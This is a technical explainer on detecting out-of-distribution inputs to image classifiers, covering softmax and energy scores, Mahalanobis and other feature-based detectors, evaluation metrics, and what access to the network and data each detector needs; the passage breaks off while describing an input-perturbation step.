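# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from the hidden features of a neural network

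## What the detectors do and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. These classifiers assign one of their classes to any picture, so a network trained on cats and dogs will label an airplane as one or the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the network may do so confidently if the airplane shares whatever features separate cats from dogs.

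An OOD detector is a procedure that runs alongside the classifier. It assigns each input an OOD score, a number that is higher the more unfamiliar the input, and rejects the input when the score passes a threshold. A person can then take over, or the system can decline to answer. Many papers print their scores with the opposite sign, so that familiar inputs score high. Most detectors in use are post-hoc, meaning that an engineer adds them to a finished network without retraining it. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), this is because retraining is usually infeasible, since the best networks are first trained on very large datasets, some of them not public.

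### From image to probabilities

A network that classifies photos as cat, dog or truck receives a photo of a cat as a grid of numbers. The first layer computes weighted sums over small patches of the grid and passes each sum through a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns such as ears or wheels.

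The last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, turns the photo into one vector of activations. The photo's features are its activation vector at a chosen hidden layer. In SwinV2-B, an image network that Müller and Hein examine, the penultimate vector has 1,024 entries.

The final step is linear. For each class the network multiplies the features by that class's weights, sums them and adds a constant, which gives the class score, or logit. Suppose the cat photo gets logits of 9 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for truck. The softmax function then turns logits z into probabilities:

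p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3)]

Here exp(9) is about 8,103, exp(4) about 54.6 and exp(1) about 2.7. They add up to about 8,160, so "cat" gets 8,103 / 8,160, or 99.3%. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an OOD input comes from a different one. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) separates semantic shift, where the inputs belong to classes absent from training, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. For the cat-dog-truck network, a giraffe is a semantic shift and a blurred dog is a covariate shift. By the literal definition, both are OOD, but the main benchmarks count only the giraffe.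 *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the standard test suite for image classifiers, treats the blurred dog as ID because a good classifier should still recognise it.

Researchers also grade OOD inputs by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs do not. *COOkeD* (2025) calls a dataset near-OOD if it differs only in having new classes, and far-OOD if its images also look different. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues use other small object photos as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. For ImageNet-1K, with its 1,000 varied classes, they found no clear way to separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped the datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them and labeled the hardest ones near-OOD.

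Detecting OOD inputs is different from detecting misclassified inputs, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treated these as two problems in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes OOD inputs that a network classifies correctly, where a good detector rejects a correct answer, and ID inputs that the network misclassifies. These errors on ID inputs can be common. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, mislabelled 20.7% of its test images, and a perfect OOD detector would have accepted all of those images.

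Papers on OOD detection usually justify the work by the need to catch failures. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that the task they test does not match that purpose. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for evaluating misclassification detection and OOD detection together, and finds that current metrics still largely measure them separately.

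### Two scores from the output layer

The oldest standard score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It is the probability the network assigns to its predicted class, and a low value suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. It can be subtracted from 1 so that higher scores indicate less familiar inputs.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a replacement, the energy score, which uses the logits directly:

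E = −log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3)]

Large logits give a low energy, and higher energy means a less familiar input. The general formula includes a temperature that rescales the logits, but Liu and colleagues found that raising it above 1 made the score worse, so it is usually left at 1. Neither score needs training data or labels. The first needs only the output probabilities, and the energy score needs the logits.

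Three invented inputs to the cat-dog-truck network show how the scores differ.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Largest probability | 1 − largest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photo of a cat | 9, 4, 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −9.007 |
| Photo of a cat beside a dog | 8, 7.9, 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | −8.645 |
| Airplane | 5, 0, −3 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −5.007 |

The airplane's logits are each 4 lower than the cat photo's. Subtracting 4 multiplies every exponential by exp(−4), which cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities are identical, but the energy rises by 4. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) had already pointed out that shifting all the logits by the same amount changes the sum of exponentials without affecting the classification.

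Liu and colleagues show a real pair of images that behaves much like the invented one. A CIFAR-10 photo and a street-number image from another dataset, SVHN, had maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They also explain why softmax loses this difference. The log of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit (for the cat photo, −9.007 + 9 = −0.007). ID inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher largest logit, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between ID and OOD inputs.

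Energy tends to be low for familiar inputs because training raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others. Once the correct logit is the largest, it dominates the sum of exponentials, and the energy of training inputs tends to fall. This doesn't guarantee anything about inputs from elsewhere, since the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities and so doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits. *TriScore* (2026) builds on the energy score but addresses another weakness. Some classes get systematically larger logits than others on ID data, so part of the energy reflects the class rather than the input. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit first, which requires some ID data.

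The middle row of the table shows a different failure. The photo is an ordinary ID input, but maximum softmax probability ranks it as the most suspicious of the three because two labels fit. Energy handles this example well, though Li and colleagues found that on real data, logit-based scores in general hardly separated OOD images from ImageNet photos that human annotators had given several valid labels.

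### High confidence far from the training data

Softmax is a ratio. It measures each logit against the others, and no term in it measures whether any of the classes fits.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result for ReLU networks. When almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, the probability the network gives to one class goes to 1. This happens because a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Once α is large enough, the scaled input stays in a single region, where each logit changes in proportion to α at its own rate. If the rate is 2 for cat, 1.5 for dog and lower still for truck, the gap between the cat and dog logits is about 5 at α = 10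 and about 50 at α = 100, so the probability of "cat" goes to 1 as α grows. The only condition is that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region, which a normally trained network will hardly ever violate.

Energy does no better in this example. As the cat logit grows, the energy falls, and the input scores as more and more familiar. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. They note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image cannot be scaled up forever. But classifiers can still give nonsense images high confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

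Some classifiers don't have this defect. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Far from all of these points, every logit approaches zero and the class probabilities become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues give a bound on the distance sufficient for this to happen. Ordinary networks have no built-in measure of distance from the training data, but feature-based detectors add one after training.

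### Scores from the hidden features

Before deployment, an engineer runs training inputs through the network, records their features at some hidden layer, and builds a description of where those features fall. At test time, the detector computes a new input's features and scores how poorly they match the description. This requires access to hidden activations and, in most versions, training data.

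Features can carry information that the logits lack. With 1,024 features and three classes, a feature vector can move in at least 1,021 independent directions without changing any logit. The feature vector of an airplane image could lie far from those of all training images along one of these directions and still produce exactly the same logits as a cat image.

The logits are a function of the features, so when an OOD input has the same features as an ID input, no score computed from either can tell them apart. Li and colleagues came close to this case when they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', because nothing in training had required the network to separate the two. A standard feature-based detector gave a random dog a higher score than a random ID image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50%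 by chance.

Feature-based detectors divide roughly by how they describe the training features. Some fit a probability density p to the training feature vectors and score each input by −log p, so an input scores high if its features lie where training features are rare. The model may use one Gaussian per class or a more flexible distribution. Researchers have also fitted densities to raw images, but these models can give OOD images a higher likelihood than ID images.

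Other detectors use geometric measures without estimating a density. They may compute the distance to the nearest class average or to the nearest stored training examples, or the length of the part of a feature vector that lies outside the subspace of the training features. Some use which neurons are active. For example, with two features, the cat average might be (3, 1) and the dog average (1, 3). A new input at (6, 6) has a squared distance of 34 from both averages, while a typical cat at (3.5, 1.2) has a squared distance of only 0.29 from the cat average.

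The two families overlap. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort post-hoc detectors into five groups and put the Mahalanobis distance among the distance-based ones. It is a squared distance to a class average, measured in units of the data's spread in each direction. But for a Gaussian, −log p is half that distance plus a constant, so Müller and Hein treat the method as an implicit probability model whose assumptions can be checked against the features.

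### Thresholds, FPR95 and AUROC

A score turns into a decision only with a threshold. For comparing detectors, the usual choice is the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs; a deployed system may need a different one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts at that threshold, and lower is better. Consider a detector that gives these scores:

| Inputs | OOD scores |
|---|---|
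| 20 ID | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 5.2 |
| 10 OOD | 1.7, 2.7, 3.4, 3.6, 4.0, 4.4, 4.9, 5.5, 6.3, 7.0 |

Accepting 95% of the ID inputs means accepting 19 of the 20, so the threshold is 3.1 and the detector rejects any input that scores above it. Two of the 10 OOD inputs score below the threshold, at 1.7 and 2.7, so the detector accepts them. FPR95 is therefore 2/10, or 20%.

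Some papers instead report the share of OOD inputs detected, often as "TNR at 95% TPR". This is 100% minus FPR95, so 80% here, and higher is better. FPR95 can also mean two things, depending on which inputs count as positives. The definition above treats ID inputs as the positives. Zhang and colleagues define OOD inputs as the positives, which makes FPR95 the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, the detector has to catch all ten OOD inputs to reach at least 95%. This requires a threshold below 1.7, at which the detector rejects 9 of the 20 ID inputs, or 45%.

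AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so chance performance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. The lists above form 200 pairs, and the OOD input has the higher score in 183 of them, so the AUROC is 91.5%. The AUROC stays the same if we swap which group counts as positive and flip the sign of the score to match.

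AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can do well on it even when its raw scores are misleading. The digit classifier that gave noise an average probability of 91% still reached an AUROC of 90% on that noise, because it usually gave real digits even higher probabilities.

The two measures can also rank detectors differently. Liu and colleagues report that, on a CIFAR-10 network, energy had the better FPR95 on the Textures dataset (52.79% against 59.28%) but the worse AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%). Averaged over six OOD datasets, energy cut FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% but raised AUROC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. Detectors tend to make more errors on larger problems. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, and the output-based scores, including energy, had an average FPR95 above 60%.

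## Settling what access the detector has

Before choosing a detector, an engineer has to settle which parts of the network the detector can use and which data are available. Papers usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. These terms come from security and software testing, and describe how much of a system's inner workings a person can see. In OOD detection, authors use "white-box" in different senses, so a detector that one paper lists as white-box may need data that another paper's white-box setting rules out.

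### Three meanings of "white-box"

*IGEOOD* (Gomes et al., 2022) grades access by the parts of the network a detector can use. A black-box detector gets only the logits. A grey-box detector can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would change the output, but must still base its score on the output probabilities. A white-box detector can use the outputs of every hidden layer.

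*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) classifies methods by the resources they require, to identify which ones people can apply in practice. Black-box methods need only inputs and outputs. White-box methods need the weights and the architecture, so they work on a downloaded network. Open-box methods need training data, separate OOD samples or a change to the training procedure.

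Begon and Geurts (2021), in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, assume access to the network's exact structure and all its parameters ("white-box"), but to no samples, whether ID or OOD ("sample-free").

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average. Gomes and colleagues class it as white-box because it uses hidden layers. Jelenić and colleagues class it as open-box because it needs training data to estimate the averages, and Begon and Geurts can't use it for the same reason.

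Papers also differ in how they categorize ODIN, a 2018 detector. ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and uses gradients to alter each image slightly before taking the maximum softmax probability. Gomes and colleagues call it grey-box because it uses gradients. Jelenić and colleagues class it as open-box because its tuning uses OOD samples. Begon and Geurts accept it as sample-free if the user keeps the default settings, but they point out that the default size of the alteration comes from work on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the three ID datasets in their own tests.

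| Authors | What "white-box" covers | Training data | Mahalanobis detector | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes and colleagues | Outputs of all hidden layers | Assumed at every level | White-box | Grey-box |
| Jelenić and colleagues | Weights and architecture | Not included | Open-box | Open-box |
| Begon and Geurts | Exact structure and all parameters | Ruled out separately, as "sample-free" | Not usable | Usable with default settings |

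Neighbouring fields also use the term "white-box" inconsistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune a model as white-box access, and puts training data in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey of attacks that reveal whether a model's training data contained a given example, includes the full training set in white-box access. So does *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations of incidents involving AI systems.

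Similarly, "post-hoc" rules out retraining but does not specify which data the detector may use. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks, defines the term to also rule out calibration on OOD samples, but still allows the use of ID data.

### Seven separate requirements

A detector's needs are clearer when listed separately, and three of them concern the network: hidden activations, weights and gradients. Anyone who holds the weights and knows the architecture can run the network and compute the activations and gradients. But access to activations doesn't guarantee access to weights, because an online service may return a feature vector for each input and keep its weights private. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, where users can run any process on a model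 but cannot copy its parameters. This would be enough for any computation on the network that the detectors here require.

Training inputs and class labels are separate requirements too. A nearest-neighbour detector needs training inputs but no labels, while a Mahalanobis detector also needs labels to compute an average for each class. Jelenić and colleagues describe distance-based methods as needing training data during prediction, unless they intervene in training. This fits nearest-neighbour detectors, which keep the features of training examples, but a Mahalanobis detector needs the training inputs only once, to compute the class averages and covariance that it keeps. A developer who cannot release the inputs could therefore still release these statistics, if privacy rules allow it.

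Even a detector that uses only the logits may rely on sample OOD data to tune its settings. Gomes and colleagues tuned their black-box detector on each of nine OOD datasets in turn, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, the detector caught between 63.4% and 72.0% of the remaining OOD inputs, depending on the tuning dataset.

The last requirement is control over training. Lu and colleagues divide methods mainly on this basis, into "training-driven" methods, which shape how the network learns, and "training-agnostic" ones, which start from a trained network.

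The table shows which of these requirements each main detector family has. "Some" means only some versions of the detector need the item, and "optional" means the detector works without it, although published results may depend on it.

| Detector family | Hidden activations | Weights | Gradients | Training inputs | Class labels | Sample OOD data | Control over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
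| Maximum softmax probability, energy | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| ODIN | – | yes | yes | – | – | optional | – |
| Mahalanobis | yes | – | optional | yes | yes | optional | – |
| Mixtures and other densities on features | yes | – | – | yes | some | – | – |
| Nearest neighbours | yes | – | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Subspace of the training features | yes | some | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Subspace of the classifier's weights | yes | last layer | – | – | – | – | – |
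| Edited activations | yes | later layers | – | some | – | optional | – |
| Smoothness between layers (BLOOD) | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Retraining for detection | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | some | yes |

Whether a detector uses hidden features is a poor guide to whether it needs data for fitting. The *Detectors* page of the pytorch-ood library's documentation lists 35 detectors, and users must fit 20 of them on ID data. Three of the nine detectors that use only logits need fitting, while five of the 20 that use hidden features do not. Another library, from deel-ai, lists separately whether each detector needs a dataset for fitting and whether it uses internal features.

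### One distance at three levels of access

Igeood, the detector that Gomes and colleagues propose, is useful for seeing what more access gains because it uses the Fisher-Rao distance at all three of their access levels. This is a distance between two probability distributions of the same family. If we gradually change one distribution into the other, each small step has a length that reflects how distinguishable the distributions before and after it are, so moving a class probability from 0.01 to 0.02 counts for more than moving it from 0.50 to 0.51. The Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the shortest route.

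At the logit level, the two distributions are sets of class probabilities, p and q. For three classes the distance is:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos[√(p_1 q_1) + √(p_2 q_2) + √(p_3 q_3)]

The square roots of a set of probabilities form a vector of length 1, since their squares add up to 1. Doubling that vector gives a point on a sphere of radius 2, and the formula gives the length of the arc between two such points. This distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and π when no class has a nonzero probability in both sets.

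Before deployment, the engineer finds a centroid for each class, which is the output with the smallest average distance to the outputs of that class's training images. Even black-box Igeood therefore needs labelled training data. At test time, Igeood adds up the distances from the new output to all the centroids. A confident output lies near one centroid and far from all the others, so a large sum indicates a familiar input, and the OOD score is the negative of the sum.

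For the cat-dog-truck network, suppose each centroid has 0.98 for its own class and 0.01 for each of the other two. An output equal to the cat centroid has distances of 0, 2.72 and 2.72, for a total of about 5.4. An output of one third for each class has a distance of 1.63 from every centroid, for a total of about 4.9, so it gets the higher OOD score. Gomes and colleagues also tried only the distance to the nearest centroid, but the sum worked slightly better.

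This version has the same weakness as maximum softmax probability. The airplane in the earlier example had the same probabilities as the clear cat photo, so it gets the same score. Grey-box Igeood uses the same formula but first alters the image slightly in the direction that increases the sum.

At a hidden layer, the distributions are Gaussians. The engineer computes a mean for each class and, for each feature, one standard deviation σ that all classes share. A single test input has no spread of its own, so Igeood treats its features as the mean of a Gaussian with the training spread. If a feature has the value x and the class mean is μ, the distance for that feature simplifies to:

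ρ = 2√2 · arcsinh[|x − μ| / (2√2 σ)]

Igeood squares these distances, adds them over all features, takes the square root and keeps the result for the nearest class. A feature one standard deviation from the mean contributes a distance of 0.98, and a feature ten standard deviations away contributes only 5.6. Extreme values in a few features therefore count for less than in a Mahalanobis distance.

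The Fisher-Rao distance between two Gaussians equals the unsquared Mahalanobis distance if the route between them can pass only through Gaussians with the same covariance. Igeood's formula also allows a shorter route through wider Gaussians. The formula leaves out correlations between features, partly because nobody has found a closed formula for the Fisher-Rao distance between Gaussians with arbitrary means and covariances.

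White-box Igeood takes a weighted sum of the logit score and the layer scores, with weights fitted by logistic regression on validation examples. When OOD samples are available, a variant called Igeood+ also fits a Gaussian to their features and adds the input's distance from that Gaussian as another term.

### What the extra access gained

Gomes and colleagues tested six image classifiers. They trained a DenseNet and a ResNet on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (images of street numbers). The table gives the average share of OOD inputs detected (100% minus FPR95) when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

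| Access and tuning | Igeood | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 51.6% | Energy: 51.1% |
| Grey-box | 54.9% | ODIN: 55.8% |
| White-box, tuned on adversarial images | 79.5% | Mahalanobis: 77.0% |
| White-box, tuned on 1,000 images from the OOD test set | 92.9% (Igeood+) | Mahalanobis: 81.1% |

Gradients added about three points to Igeood, and hidden layers added nearly 25 more. The comparison between access levels isn't exact, because the tuning data also changed. Gomes and colleagues used iSUN, a set of scenery photos, for the black-box and grey-box detectors. For the first white-box test they used adversarial images, which are training images altered to make the classifier fail. The Mahalanobis detector performed about as well as Igeood in that test, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the hidden features rather than the choice of distance.

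With adversarial tuning, Igeood beat the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, by an average of 2.5 points. It won on only three of the six classifiers, but its gains of 10.5 and 7.7 points on the two CIFAR-100 networks outweighed its losses elsewhere.

With tuning on OOD data, Gomes and colleagues report in their introduction that Igeood+ gains 11.2 points over the Mahalanobis detector, although the averages in their results table differ by 11.8. Both detectors received 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset as the test images. The Mahalanobis detector used them only for tuning, while Igeood+ also fitted a Gaussian to them, so the gap reflects how much each detector took from the OOD samples as well as which distance it used. Few deployed systems have the OOD samples that this larger gain depends on. Begon and Geurts argue that it is generally very difficult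 to predict what OOD inputs will look like, since they often result from human mistakes or faulty equipment.

These results are from 2022, on 32-by-32-pixel images, and even then Igeood was not clearly the best detector. Gomes and colleagues also collected published figures for detectors tuned without OOD samples. Among these, a detector based on Gram matrices, which record how features within a layer vary together, had a higher average than Igeood on four of the six classifiers.

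### Three common situations

A team that trained its own model can use any row of the requirements table, provided it still has the data. Begon and Geurts note that training data can disappear through carelessness or lack of storage, so it makes sense to save the training features and labels when training ends. pytorch-ood can fit its feature-based detectors directly on stored features, without running the network again. For networks of the size used on CIFAR, the computation is usually small. Gomes and colleagues needed 83 seconds on one GPU to compute the logits of a CIFAR training set, and at most another 11 seconds to find the class centroids. The team may also have OOD inputs from earlier failures, which are useful for tuning if future failures are likely to be similar.

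Someone who downloads a model often gets its weights but not its training data. Jelenić and colleagues cite the Hugging Face Transformers library, where many community models come without complete training data or details of how they were trained. Begon and Geurts list reasons the data may be missing, including privacy rules, the size of the dataset and companies' reluctance to share data with competitors.

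The user can still compute the output scores, ODIN with default settings, and hidden-layer scores that need no samples. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds one such score from the classifier's weights. The score measures how much of a feature vector is lost when it is mapped into the subspace of features that affects the logits.

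Detectors that don't use training data can be less accurate. Jelenić and colleagues compared detectors on 16 combinations of a language model and a text dataset. In 15 of them, the Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than BLOOD, their own method, which needs only the weights. A user without training data also has to collect ID inputs to set a threshold. Many can, because they have inputs from the task for which they downloaded the model. But those inputs may differ from the training data, so a detector fitted to them would measure how similar an input is to the user's task data rather than to the training set.

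With a hosted model, the scores a detector can compute depend on what the service returns. Class probabilities are enough to compute the maximum softmax probability but not the energy score, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. If the service returns only the name of the predicted class, the detector can compute neither score.

Some services return embeddings, which are feature vectors for each input. The user can send in their own ID examples, store the embeddings and fit a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector without seeing the weights. This detector uses white-box information by Gomes and colleagues' definition, even though the model is closed. It can find only differences that the embeddings preserve, and the service has to keep using the same model because a new version could change every embedding.

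Results from regression networks, which predict numbers instead of classes, also suggest that outputs alone give limited warning of OOD inputs. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) tested models that estimate another network's errors without access to its parameters. On OOD data, these models did much worse than an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. The error-estimating models improved markedly when their training data included blurred and recoloured images.

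### The attacker's access

The same terms also describe what an attacker knows, and in that usage the detector is part of the system under attack. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only the classifier's inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights and gradients, but doesn't know the defence. A white-box attacker knows both.

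An attacker's access can differ from the defender's. A company that hosts its own model can run a detector on every hidden layer while outsiders see only the outputs. If the company publishes the weights, an attacker can compute the same features and gradients as the company. That attacker is grey-box while the detector and its stored class averages stay secret, and becomes white-box if they leak.

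Researchers sometimes misapply these labels. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* notes that some research described as black-box actually gives the attacker grey-box knowledge. The error matters for a detector meant to stop deliberately crafted inputs. A detector that is secure against a white-box attacker is also secure against weaker ones, but one that passes a black-box or grey-box test may still fail against a white-box attacker.

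## Fitting a Gaussian to each class

An engineer can build the Mahalanobis detector from hidden activations and labelled training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* as an addition to any trained softmax classifier. The detector models the features of each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread in every direction. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) still count such detectors among the strong baselines for image networks, but find that the same detector can do well on one pretrained network and fail on another.

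### From training features to a score

Fitting the detector takes one pass over the training data and a little linear algebra.

1. Run each of the N training images through the network and record its feature vector f_i at the penultimate layer.
2. For each class c, average the feature vectors of its N_c images to get the class mean:

μ_c = (1/N_c) · [sum of f_i over the images i in class c]

3. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and pool all the differences into one shared covariance matrix S, where y_i is the label of image i:

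S = (1/N) · [sum over all i of (f_i − μ_{y_i})(f_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ]

4. For a new input x with features f, compute the Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

OOD score(x) = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

S has one row and one column for each feature. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. Because step 3 subtracts the class means first, S measures the spread within classes, not the differences between class means. Lee and colleagues use the negative of the score.

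In an example with two features, class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (6, 0). The shared covariance is diag(4, 0.25), so the features are uncorrelated and have variances of 4 and 0.25. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to a class mean is then the squared difference in each feature divided by that feature's variance, summed over the two features.

| Point | Ordinary distance to the nearest mean | Mahalanobis distance to A | Mahalanobis distance to B | OOD score |
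|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (3, 0) | 3 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Q = (0, 2) | 2 | 4/0.25 = 16 | 36/4 + 4/0.25 = 25 | 16 |

Q is closer to a class mean than P is in ordinary distance, but its OOD score is seven times as high. P is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of A in a direction where the class varies a lot, and Q is four standard deviations away in a direction where it hardly varies. If class A is Gaussian, about 32% of its members have a larger Mahalanobis distance than P, and about one in 3,000 has a larger distance than Q.

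Real features are correlated, but the calculation is the same after a rotation. The eigenvectors of S are perpendicular directions along which the training features vary independently of each other, in the sense of having zero correlation, and each eigenvalue λ_i is the variance along one of them. If y_i is the difference between the input and the class mean along direction i, the distance is

y_1²/λ_1 + y_2²/λ_2 + ... + y_d²/λ_d

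Each term averages 1 over the training data when the distance is measured to an input's own class mean. With 1,024 features, an ordinary training image therefore has a distance of about 1,024 from its class mean, so the engineer can interpret a raw score only by comparing it with the scores of other ID inputs.

### Why Gaussians

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model by a link between it and the softmax function. Suppose that the features of every class follow a Gaussian, with a separate mean for each class and the same covariance S for all. The log-density of features f in class c is then

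log p(f | c) = −½ (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c) + constant

The constant depends only on S, so it is the same for every class. Multiplying out the product gives

log p(f | c) = −½ fᵀS⁻¹f + μ_cᵀS⁻¹f − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + constant

To get the probability of each class given the features, Bayes' rule multiplies each density by π_c, the share of inputs in class c, and divides by the total over all classes. The term −½ fᵀS⁻¹f does not involve c, so it cancels, as does the constant. The result is a softmax over these logits:

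z_c = μ_cᵀS⁻¹f − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a network's final layer. This model is called linear discriminant analysis, a special case of Gaussian discriminant analysis. If each class had its own covariance, the squared term would differ between classes and not cancel, so the logits would not be linear.

The cancelled term also makes the distance useful for detection. In the example, with both classes equally common, the logit is 0 for A and 1.5f_1 − 4.5 for B. At P both logits are 0, so each class gets a probability of 50%. At Q the logit for B is −4.5, so A gets 98.9%. Maximum softmax probability therefore ranks P as more suspicious than Q, while the Mahalanobis distance gives the opposite ranking. Q is unusual in its second feature, which has zero weight in both logits and affects the distance only through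 fᵀS⁻¹f.

### The argument does not run backwards

The derivation shows that Gaussian features lead to a linear softmax. The detector relies on the converse, that a softmax network has Gaussian features. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian, and the argument has two gaps.

The final layer of a softmax network is linear, so its logits are linear in its penultimate features regardless of how those features are distributed or how inaccurate its predicted probabilities are.

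The other gap remains even if the network's probabilities are exactly right. Banerjee, in *An Analysis of Logistic Models*, worked out which distributions give log-odds (the log of the ratio of two class probabilities) that are linear in the features. His answer is that this happens if and only if all the classes belong to the same exponential family, meaning that their densities have the form

p(f | c) = p_0(f) · exp(θ_c · f − ψ(θ_c))

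Here θ_c is a vector that differs between classes, and ψ scales each density so that it integrates to 1. p_0 can be any density, so Gaussians with a shared covariance are one of infinitely many cases.

A counterexample is a single feature f that is never negative, like the output of a ReLU, with density exp(−f) in class A and ½ exp(−f/2) in class B. The log of the ratio of B's density to A's is f/2 − 0.69. This is linear in f, so a softmax layer can give the exact class probabilities when the classes are equally common. Yet neither density is Gaussian, since both are highest at zero and fall from there, and the variances differ (1 for A and 4 for B).

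Lee and colleagues also concluded from an experiment that the trained features fit the Gaussian model. They assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance, and found that a ResNet classified CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN about as accurately this way as with its softmax layer.

Classification accuracy is a weak test of that model because it depends on only a few of the directions used in the distance. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, examined the 512 features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier using only the nine directions of largest variance reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, while one using the other 503 reached 20.5%. The other 503 directions were more useful for OOD detection. With SVHN images as the OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis distance over those 503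 had an AUROC of 94.05%, slightly above the 93.92% for all 512. Over the nine directions, its AUROC was 88.09%, below the 89.33% of ordinary distance.

Like Q, the OOD images in this test departed from the training data in directions where training features hardly vary. Kamoi and Kobayashi then dropped the class labels and fitted a single Gaussian to all the training features. The single Gaussian also had an AUROC of 93.92%, so using class means did not improve detection on this pair of datasets.

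The detector's success is therefore poor evidence for the assumptions behind it. Kamoi and Kobayashi call the shared covariance implausible, and Müller and Hein find that the assumptions do not hold for the features of networks in current use.

### A gradient step and a sum over layers

Lee and colleagues made two additions to the basic score. The first is to alter the image slightly before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class mean, computes the gradient of the distance to it with respect to every pixel, and moves each pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance:

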